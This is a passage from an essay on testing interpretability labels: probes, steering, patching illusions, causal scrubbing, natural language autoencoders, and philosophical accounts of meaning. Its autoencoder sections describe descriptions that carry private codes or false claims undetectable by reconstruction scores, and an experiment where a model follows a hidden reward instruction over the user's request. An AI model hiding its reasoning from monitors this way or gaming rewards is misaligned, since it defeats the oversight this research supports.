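An intervention that did nothing would score about 50% by this formula, because it would leave every other fact alone but never change the target. On cities and other items that had not appeared in training, features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%, and distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on the results of swaps, scored 56.5%. The best method, a version of distributed alignment search that Huang and colleagues also trained to leave the other facts unchanged, scored 60.1%, which is not much better than no intervention.

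All five methods that trained on labels or on the results of swaps had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Because different methods had trouble with the same pairs, the cause may be how the model stores these facts.

The Iso score, however, is a fair test only when the other properties don't follow from the target, as with service and food. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a network that represents the new country should also change its answer about the continent. That change would lower the Iso score, though the earlier experiment that moved Tiberias to Morocco counted such a change as a success. On the inferential view, a feature that passed the isolation test in such a case would be suspect.

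### Features that look separate until somebody steers them

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that look separate can also be controlled separately. They generated sentences with known values for four properties: active or passive voice, present or past tense, sentiment, and subject matter (such as science or fantasy). They then examined sparse autoencoder features in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

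Most features' activations were sensitive to only one of the four properties, although each property was spread over about ten features. Steering a feature should therefore have left the other properties unchanged, even if it failed to change the one the feature was sensitive to.

The researchers found the best feature for each value, such as "past tense", set that feature to five times its normal maximum, and measured the changes with probes in the last layer. The intended value increased, but so did several unrelated ones. The researchers then divided each feature's effect on its intended value by the sum of its effects on the seven to nine values of the other three properties. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Because the effects on the other values are added together, a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that any single side effect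 was larger than the intended one. Still, steering a text's sentiment might also have changed its tense.

The side effects occurred because each feature affected several properties by itself, not because the features interacted. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects.

This experiment used artificial sentences and strong steering, and a feature set to five times its maximum may have effects it never has in ordinary text. But the result shows that discriminant evidence from activations cannot replace discriminant evidence from interventions. Evidence from interventions probably cannot replace evidence from activations either, since a feature could control only one property and still respond to several.

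### Depth in bracket sequences

A network may also encode a property in readable form without using it. Language models are too complicated for anyone to know in advance which properties a task requires, so Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny networks on sequences of brackets. Depth is the number of brackets still open, so in the sequence ([{}]) it is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to know the type of the most recent bracket that is still open.

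A probe could read the depth from the activations moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67 between its estimates and the true values, but ablating the direction it found barely changed how well the networks closed distant brackets. Closing them depended on attention, the mechanism by which this type of network fetches information from earlier positions. When the researchers stopped a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random connection.

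It makes sense that the networks could do this task without depth, since knowing that three brackets are open doesn't tell you which kind to close. A task that required counting might have given a different result.

The ablation may also have come too late, because the probes had read the output of the last layer, after the network had finished searching for the correct bracket. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed directions found by their probes from the numbers that determine where attention goes. The share of attention on the correct bracket then fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, so the network apparently used some of the information in these directions to find the bracket. An ablation that has no effect shows only that the network no longer needed the direction at that point, or could get the same information elsewhere.

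### A truth probe and the answer "True"

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to give wrong answers about factual statements. They then ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

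Ablating 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% of the model's answers. Ablating 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating 16 random features changed 1%. The features that ranked highly only for the probe had a much larger effect on the probe's reading. Part of this was expected, because the researchers had chosen the first group for its influence on the answer. But the comparison shows that a single probe direction can combine features the model relies on with others that mainly affect the probe's reading.

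Even the influential features may not represent truth. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues' explanation is that the features supplied evidence for "True". A feature that merely inclined the model to write the word "True" would produce the same pattern. Asking the model to choose between statements A and B could separate these explanations, because the correct answer would never be the word "True".

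### How a patch can open a dormant path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap along a direction can succeed through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. So a successful swap, treated so far as evidence that the network uses the feature, doesn't prove that it does.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and then computes its output as

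(0 × first) + (2 × second) + (1 × third)

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, which gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in a value from a run on 5, where the activations were (5, 0, 5). The researcher patches only along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two neurons equally and leaves the third unchanged. The dot products with this direction are about 0.71 for the first run and 3.54 for the second. Adding the difference of 2.83 along the direction raises each of the first two neurons by 2, so the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

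The patch worked perfectly, although neither neuron normally carries information to the output. The patch copied the difference between 1 and 5 from the disconnected neuron to the dormant neuron, which can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the language model GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to" with the right name, "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name to do this. Makelov's team used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes this position. They then patched the model's activation along that direction with the activation from sentences with the two names in the other order, which should make the model prefer "John".

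They looked in a middle layer's MLP, which had seemed to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream, the running total that every part of the network adds to and that later layers read. The figures show how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What the researchers patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
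|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP direction carried the position, copying all of the MLP's activations should have transferred the position too. Instead, copying them made the model slightly more confident of the right name. Removing the direction's disconnected part also removed most of its effect. The residual stream direction passed both checks. In this model, at least three-quarters of the dimensions of an MLP's activations have no effect on its output, so many disconnected directions are possible. Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in MLPs.

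### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that such cases reflect how networks distribute information, and that the check for them can reject good explanations.

They illustrate this with the third neuron of the copying network, which plainly carries the number. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the one neuron that does the copying.

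This calculation depends on a choice of scale. The remaining part has a length of about 0.45, but directions are normally rescaled to length 1 before patching. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. The misleading direction also passes, because it points the same way once its disconnected part is removed. The check therefore can't distinguish the two in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the three activations can make the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the network.

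The other objections in the reply are stronger. Patching the MLP direction removed 46.7% of the preference for the right name, but it made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues would have counted that as finding nothing, and they point out that a patch can remove half of a very slight preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, so a part that consistently accounts for half of the effect matters.

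The reply also criticises a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts to make a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained on one pair may only produce the answer it was trained to produce. It is safer to train on many examples and test on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did in the task with names.

The two groups agree about the facts on that task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the name's position represented in the residual stream, where 70% of swaps succeeded, and hardly any sign of it in the MLP.

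### Which tests exclude which rivals

Suppose a feature is labeled "good service" in a network that can answer questions about a restaurant. Several other interpretations of the feature might fit the same evidence, and each needs a different test.

| Rival account | Test | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| It represents good food | Edit only the service | The feature's activity changes by about the full gap |
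| It represents a mixture of service and food | Edit only the food | Its activity changes no more than after a placebo edit |
| The network doesn't use it | Swap its value between reviews | Answers about the service change, and more than after a random swap |
| It controls opinions of the whole restaurant | Make the same swap and ask about the food | Answers about the food stay the same |
| The swap works through a dormant path | Remove the disconnected part, and separately patch all the activations there | The effect remains in both cases |

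The first two tests show what the feature responds to, and the other three show what it does. A label needs both kinds of evidence about the same feature, which may be hard to get. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Arad and colleagues in which the features that detected a concept in the input barely overlapped with those that controlled it in the output. If one feature passes only the editing tests and another passes only the swaps, the label isn't fully supported for either.

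These tests can't exclude a rival concept that applies in exactly the same cases as the target. Distinguishing "equilateral triangle" from "equiangular triangle", for example, still requires the earlier test of how readily the network draws each conclusion.

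## Can a feature be replaced by a description of it?

Someone could read a text, use a feature's label to estimate how active the feature should be, and put that estimate into the network in place of the real value. If the label captures everything about the feature that affects the network's output, the network should work just as well with the estimate.

An engineer might run the substitution test by replacing a feature with a description of it, rather than replacing a word with a feature. This is stricter than scoring a description by how well it predicts the feature's activity, because a description can predict that activity fairly well and still omit something the rest of the network depends on.

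### Swapping activations that a hypothesis treats alike

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is an early method of this kind. It starts from the idea that if a hypothesis about a network is true, some of the network's activations are interchangeable.

Suppose we think a feature represents only whether a sentence is about coffee. Its activity on "She ordered an espresso" should then be interchangeable with its activity on "He drinks coffee at noon". To test this, a researcher replaces the feature's activity on each sentence about coffee with its activity on another random sentence about coffee, does the same among the sentences that aren't about coffee, and checks whether the network still performs as well. The layer 29 feature for the letters "coff" would probably fail this test. It should be inactive on the espresso sentence, and copying that value into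 a sentence with "coffee" could make the model less likely to write the word.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

Passing the test doesn't confirm every detail of a hypothesis. If all sentences about coffee are interchangeable, so are all six-word sentences about coffee, and the label "coffee in a six-word sentence" would pass too. The researcher also needs to swap sentences that fit the label with sentences that don't, which should change the behaviour if the label is right.

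### Borrowing a concept from another network

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared pairs of image classifiers and took the replacement values for one from the other. For each class of image, they broke a model's activations into a sum of ten concepts, each with a direction and a strength. The activations for part of a blue jay photograph might be 3 times a "tail" direction plus 1 times a "sky" direction. They trained a linear regression to predict one model's concept strengths from the other model's activations.

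The replacement test set one concept's strength to its predicted value, say 2.4 instead of 3, and left the other nine unchanged. It then rebuilt the activation from these strengths and had the model classify the image using the rebuilt activation. The baseline test did the same with strengths predicted from the model's own activations.

The worse the other model's prediction, the further the rebuilt activations were from the baseline. But the output changed only if the concept was important to the model's decision. A poor replacement for an unimportant concept can therefore pass the test, so it is worth checking what happens when the concept is deleted.

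The failures can reveal what a network lacks. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks to recognise bird species in pictures, some with an added pink square. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, so it helped identify that species. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help. The first network developed a concept for the square. The second network's activations could not predict this concept at all, though they predicted two of the first network's other concepts well.

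In another comparison, a standard network had a concept that was active on hands lifting barbells. The prediction of this concept from a second network was too strong on weight plates and too weak on people near gym equipment. This suggests that the second network had no separate concept of hands lifting weights.

A successful replacement would not show that researchers have named the concept correctly. Two networks might each have a feature that detects shiny tubes with horizontal bars, which researchers have mislabeled "airplane", and either feature could replace the other perfectly.

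### Rewriting a layer in English

To test a feature's label, we have to replace the feature with something generated from the label's words. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, using the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model.

They worked on the layer's MLP, the part that processes each position in the text separately. They first trained a substitute for it called a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 units, but only the 32 most active could contribute at any position. A language model then gave each unit a short label in the usual way.

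Next, Paulo and Belrose replaced the half of the transcoder that computes how active each unit is with predictions from Llama 3 8B. For every unit, they gave Llama the unit's label and a passage, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the unit should be active on the last token. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one, and rescaled the result to get the unit's predicted activity. The other half of the transcoder turned the 32 highest predictions into an output, which Pythia used in the rest of its computation. Testing 10,000 passages this way took about 327 million predictions.

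Pythia's loss rose about as much as if Paulo and Belrose had deleted the MLP's output, to the level of a copy that had seen only 10% to 15% of the training text. Part of the damage came from the transcoder. Even with the transcoder's true activations, Pythia did only as well as a copy that had seen 25% of the text. When they replaced only some of the units, replacing those with the best label scores did slightly better than deletion, while replacing randomly chosen units did worse. An experiment with a sparse autoencoder had similar results.

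Paulo and Belrose put most of the blame on false activations. They measure specificity in the usual statistical sense, as the share of inactive units that the predictions leave inactive. With 32 units active, 32,736 are inactive, so a specificity of 99% gives

0.01 × 32,736 ≈ 327

false activations, or about 320 in Paulo and Belrose's rounder figure. That is ten times the number of units that are really active. The table shows how quickly the errors swamp the correct predictions, even if the labels identify all 32 active units.

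| Specificity | False activations | Share of predicted activations that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

The actual specificity was around 80%. Keeping only the 32 highest predictions limits the number of false activations, but some of those 32 may be the wrong units.

The rescaling was meant to help with this by adjusting each unit's predictions to match how often and how strongly the unit is really active. An average unit is active on about one token in a thousand, so nearly all its predictions became zero. That removed most of the false activations, but also many correct ones. Without rescaling, the loss was close to that of a model with hardly any training. When Paulo and Belrose rescaled to the empirical distribution of activations, the rewritten model performed better than deletion, so some of the failure came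 from the rescaling rather than the labels.

The experiment is good evidence that one-sentence labels leave out a great deal, but weaker evidence that any particular label is wrong. "Coffee" might be the right concept for a unit even if the label isn't enough to predict how active the unit should be on "decaf". The result also depends on the model reading the labels; one more capable than Llama 3 8B might infer more from them.

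To test one label, a researcher could replace a single unit's activity with the activity predicted from that label, then do the same with rival labels. If predictions from "words beginning with 'coff'" preserved the network's behaviour better than predictions from "coffee", that would count against "coffee".

Even a perfect replacement would confirm only what the unit responds to, because the original weights still determine how its activity affects the rest of the network. Labels that apply to the same things, such as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", could lead to the same predictions and the same loss.

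### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two language models to pass an activation to each other as English text. This method describes a whole activation at once, so researchers don't have to find and label separate features first.

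Both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training tries to reduce the error

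‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers train the reconstructor by ordinary regression on descriptions paired with the activations it should produce. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes descriptions, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely.

This signal does not reward a description for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each, and first trained both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these descriptions. In later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style it had learned. In some early runs without this warm start, the verbaliser's text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

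The measure of success was the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. For example, if guessing the average gave a mean error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gave 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

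A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the model would behave the same way with the reconstructed activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to testing this by editing descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of this line, before the model had written anything, mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model was already planning its rhyme.

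They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they took the difference between the two:

Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

Adding a suitably scaled version of this difference to the model's activation at the end of the line stopped the model from ending the couplet with "rabbit". Its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

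The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, when the autoencoder worked on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The replacement may have failed in Opus 4.6 because the plan was spread over several positions or mattered more in another layer.

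Adding "mouse" to a description might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem because neither the original word nor its replacement could be the answer. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction. But its preference for even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it with the public version of the model.

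Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain invented details. For example, the autoencoder's description of a passage about the Korean Joseon dynasty cited a historical source that the passage did not mention. They advise people to look for recurring themes, give more weight to claims that appear at several positions, and check those claims by another method. In one case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 was answering English questions in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in Russian.

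They also warn that the verbaliser is a full language model, so it might infer things the activation does not contain. A sparse autoencoder is less able to do this because it only performs simple calculations on the activation.

### Identifying a state and describing its function

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation, and so allow successful reconstruction, without being right about what the activation does.

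They give the example of a description which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

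The Texas features from the Dallas experiment are another example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The two phrases would still get the same score if they led to the same reconstruction. Replacing the Texas features with California features tested the model's reasoning directly.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the edits to "rabbit" and "reward" don't answer the objection, even though changing the description changed what the model did. They say that the reconstructor produced a different activation from the edited words, and that the evidence about this activation's function came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. The reward experiment also leaves open whether the state is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain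 answers, since steering could have the same effect in all three cases.

This seems right, although the two parts of a description are not always separate. For example, "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" both helps to identify the activation and predicts what the model will do. But the reconstruction score would not measure whether the prediction was correct.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of the point. Suppose the verbaliser exchanges the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description it writes, and the reconstructor exchanges them back before it reads the text. If σ is the exchange and *z* the original description, the reconstructor ends up with

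σ⁻¹(σ(*z*)) = *z*

and every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, although a human reader would now think that the model was planning to write about a mouse. The same argument works for any consistent, reversible change in what the words mean. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly.

The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders use private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so their reconstructors probably relied mostly on the ordinary meanings of the words. But Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in small autoencoders that described artificial texts. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser depended much less on the false wording that carried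 the codes when it read the same descriptions.

Dingeto also tested a released autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. The overall score was high, but the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims. The true share may be larger, because the test is not very sensitive. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests it relied on the general topic.

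### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï also cites a summer 2026 experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave an autoencoder false descriptions to learn from. If reconstruction favours true descriptions, further training should have corrected the false ones.

Zhang and Turner trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. For the warm start, Claude wrote the usual descriptions for one autoencoder and false statements related to the text for the other. Both autoencoders then had the same training to reduce the reconstruction error. Claude Opus 4.8 split their descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judged how many were plausible, meaning true of the text.

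| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two autoencoders were almost equally good at reconstruction, but one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Training made the false descriptions slightly more plausible and the ordinary ones much less plausible, so descriptions that allowed better reconstruction were not necessarily more truthful.

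The false descriptions were partly true, however, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages, but it correctly gave "wheat" as the final word. The ending carries much of the information that the reconstructor uses. Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder on only the last paragraph of each ordinary description, which is about the end of the text, and it reached 0.67. The false details also stayed close to the text's topic and may have varied with it in ways the reconstructor could learn.

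The experiment shows that a description can identify an activation very well while most of its claims are false, but it doesn't show that pure nonsense would work. It used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training texts. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 scored lower, at 0.61, but more of its claims were plausible: 64% of those about themes, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. This comparison is rough because different models judged the claims.

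In another experiment, Zhang and Turner had Claude end every description in the warm start with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of the 780 later training steps. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping to identify any. Training seems to remove words that don't help with reconstruction, but a false claim can survive if it helps to tell one activation from another.

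### Useful descriptions with false claims

A description with many false claims can still be informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Another language model, given only a description, still chose the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

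Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders for three models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became better at distinguishing similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", but they also contained more false claims and writing faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own autoencoders, so the increase may depend on the model or on how claims are judged.

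Adding a true statement to a description can also fail to improve reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must always output a vector of length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), its squared errors in the four cases are 0, 4, 2 and 2, for an average of 2. Correctly adding "the activation is horizontal" to the description rules out half the possibilities, leaving only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the average error is still (0 + 4)/2 = 2. No other allowed output would lower it.

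Lek and colleagues therefore developed a version that rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possible activations, even when the best single guess stays the same. This version kept much of the gain in usefulness and increased false claims by less. They acknowledge that it may still reward false wording that helps predict the activation.

One could also reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones briefly at the end of training. This made the claims substantially more accurate and had little effect on most other measures. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method also works only for claims that someone can check against the text, which usually excludes claims about a state's function.

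### Testing claims about function

Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, using released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. The reader had to pick a true account of a conversation from several false ones. A score of 0% meant the reader did no better than with an unrelated description, and 100% meant a perfect ranking.

When the false accounts came from other conversations, scores for Qwen ranged from 58% to 74%, depending on the method of comparison. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, a language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same model scored between 92% and 100% when it was given the conversation itself. The descriptions were good enough to identify a conversation but little help in deciding which claims about it were true.

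Denamganaï also tested function by having both models answer multiple-choice questions with a hint and then again without it, to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had mattered, but the descriptions never mentioned this, and readers could recover little of this information from them.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on another model, Qwen3-8B. Their autoencoders got better at revealing the influence of a misleading hint during the first 100 training steps, then stopped improving. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe shows that the activations of at least two other models did contain this information, and the descriptions left it out.

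Šekrst and Geld propose checking such claims with the method from the rabbit experiment. The researcher edits only the part of the description about the state's function and compares the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. If they are the same, the reconstruction score does not support that part. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the edited description predicts.

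For the state that supposedly softens bad news, the edit might be "the model is deciding to give bad news bluntly". The model should then give the same news in harsher words. If it only used "sorry" less often but stayed just as gentle, the state would probably have more to do with the word than with the decision.

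## What can be tested when a concept has no explicit rules of meaning?

To test whether a state represents a decision to soften bad news, a researcher has to say what such a decision would lead to, and no exact rule specifies this. Most concepts lack such rules. The exceptions include logical words such as "and".

### The rules for "and"

In the system of logic that Gerhard Gentzen published in the 1930s, a logical word has introduction rules, which state what entitles someone to use it, and elimination rules, which state what follows from it. "And" needs only three, which match the implications in Harman's account of it:

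- Introduction: from P and Q, infer "P and Q".
- First elimination: from "P and Q", infer P.
- Second elimination: from "P and Q", infer Q.

Suppose a feature has the label "and". As in the test for "widower", the researcher can put the feature into a made-up word, such as "dax" in "It is raining dax it is cold". Each rule gives one check. If the network learns separately that it is raining and that it is cold, it should accept the sentence. Given only the sentence, it should conclude both that it is raining and that it is cold. The table shows how some rival concepts would do on these checks.

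| What the feature represents | Introduction | First elimination | Second elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | passes | passes | passes |
| "or" | passes | fails | fails |
| "if P, then Q" | passes | fails | fails |
| P alone, whatever Q is | passes | passes | fails |
| "neither P nor Q" | fails | fails | fails |

The checks exclude every rival to "and" whose truth depends only on the truth of its two parts, P and Q. There are 2⁴ = 16 connectives of this kind, because P and Q can be true or false in four combinations and a connective can be true or false in each. The introduction rule makes the connective true when both parts are true, and the elimination rules make it false when either part is false, so only "and" satisfies them all.

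"But" obeys the same three rules as "and", so these checks can't tell the two apart. "But" also suggests a contrast, which needs a different test. The researcher has to repeat the checks with many sentences, since the network might pass them only on sentences about the weather.

### Meaning postulates

In 1952, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed similar rules for ordinary words, called meaning postulates. One for "bachelor" is:

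For every *x*, if *x* is a bachelor, then *x* is not married.

With enough postulates of this kind, a researcher could test a feature for "bachelor" much like one for "and". The earlier test for "widower" relied on such postulates, since it assumed that a widower has, by definition, been married.

Carnap was writing about languages that logicians construct. He held that a logician decides, rather than discovers, which postulates to include, such as whether "raven" implies "black". Nobody makes these decisions for a neural network, so a researcher would have to discover which of the network's inferences belong to a word's meaning and which only reflect what it has learned about the world. Quine argued that no principled line separates the two.

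Quine's argument starts from the idea that "All bachelors are unmarried" is true by definition because "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man". One could say that two expressions mean the same if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. But if "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals, they pass that test in ordinary sentences despite differing in meaning. They fail it only in sentences such as "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart", which the swap makes false. Quine thought that we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand "true by definition", so the explanation is circular. He also thought that a list of meaning postulates doesn't help, because it shows which statements somebody has chosen but not what makes them true by definition.

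Quine also held that people can give up any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Chemists once took atoms to be indivisible, which is what the original Greek word means. Physicists later split the atom but kept the word. We can say that they learned something new about atoms or that they changed the concept, and it is hard to see what would make only one of these descriptions right.

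A failed inference in a network is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a feature has the label "fruit", and the network denies that tomatoes are fruit. It may have the botanist's concept and a false belief about tomatoes, or it may have the cook's concept and be right. (The US Supreme Court sided with the cooks in 1893, when it ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for the purpose of import duties.)

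The researcher can make some progress by testing what information the network has about tomatoes. If it classifies them as growing from flowers and containing seeds but still not as fruit, ignorance of these facts is a poor explanation, and the network more likely has the cook's concept. If its answer changes when it learns these facts, it more likely had a false belief. Quine could reply that this is only a difference of degree, but the difference still helps to predict how the network will classify cucumbers.

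### Games, birds and lions

Some concepts may have no explicit rules of meaning even for people. Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for something common to all games and found nothing. Many games have a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win or lose. Board games share some characteristics with card games, and card games share others with ball games. Wittgenstein called this a family resemblance, because relatives may resemble each other in build, eye colour or walk without all sharing any one trait. A researcher who required a feature for "game" to support the conclusion "somebody can win" might wrongly reject it.

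Membership in a category can also be a matter of degree. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares language models with people using data from three classic studies of human categories. In one, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had people rate how typical 552 items were of their categories, and they rated an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash. In another, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found that people were unsure whether some things belonged to a category. A dress is clearly clothing, but a sticking plaster is a borderline case. So a feature for "clothing" that is only slightly active on sticking plasters may fit the human concept better than one that is fully active on them.

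Even a well-known inference may not be a rule. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) points out that people accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. A network that always concluded that a lion had a mane would be wrong about lionesses and cubs, but one that never connected lions with manes would lack something most people know about lions.

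### Plus and quus

Having an exact rule doesn't remove every difficulty, because a researcher can only observe a finite number of cases. Saul Kripke made this problem famous in 1982 with an invented operation called "quus". For two numbers *x* and *y*,

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, so everything they have done so far fits both "plus" and "quus". When they work out 68 + 57, the answer should be 125 if they have always meant "plus" and 5 if they have always meant "quus". Kripke asked what fact about the person makes one of these answers correct.

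A researcher can give the network 68 + 57. An answer of 125 rules out this version of quus, but not a version that departs from addition at some number larger than any the researcher has tried. Looking inside the network helps more. If the same parts of the network add every pair of digits, an exception at a particular number would need some extra mechanism, which the researcher can look for.

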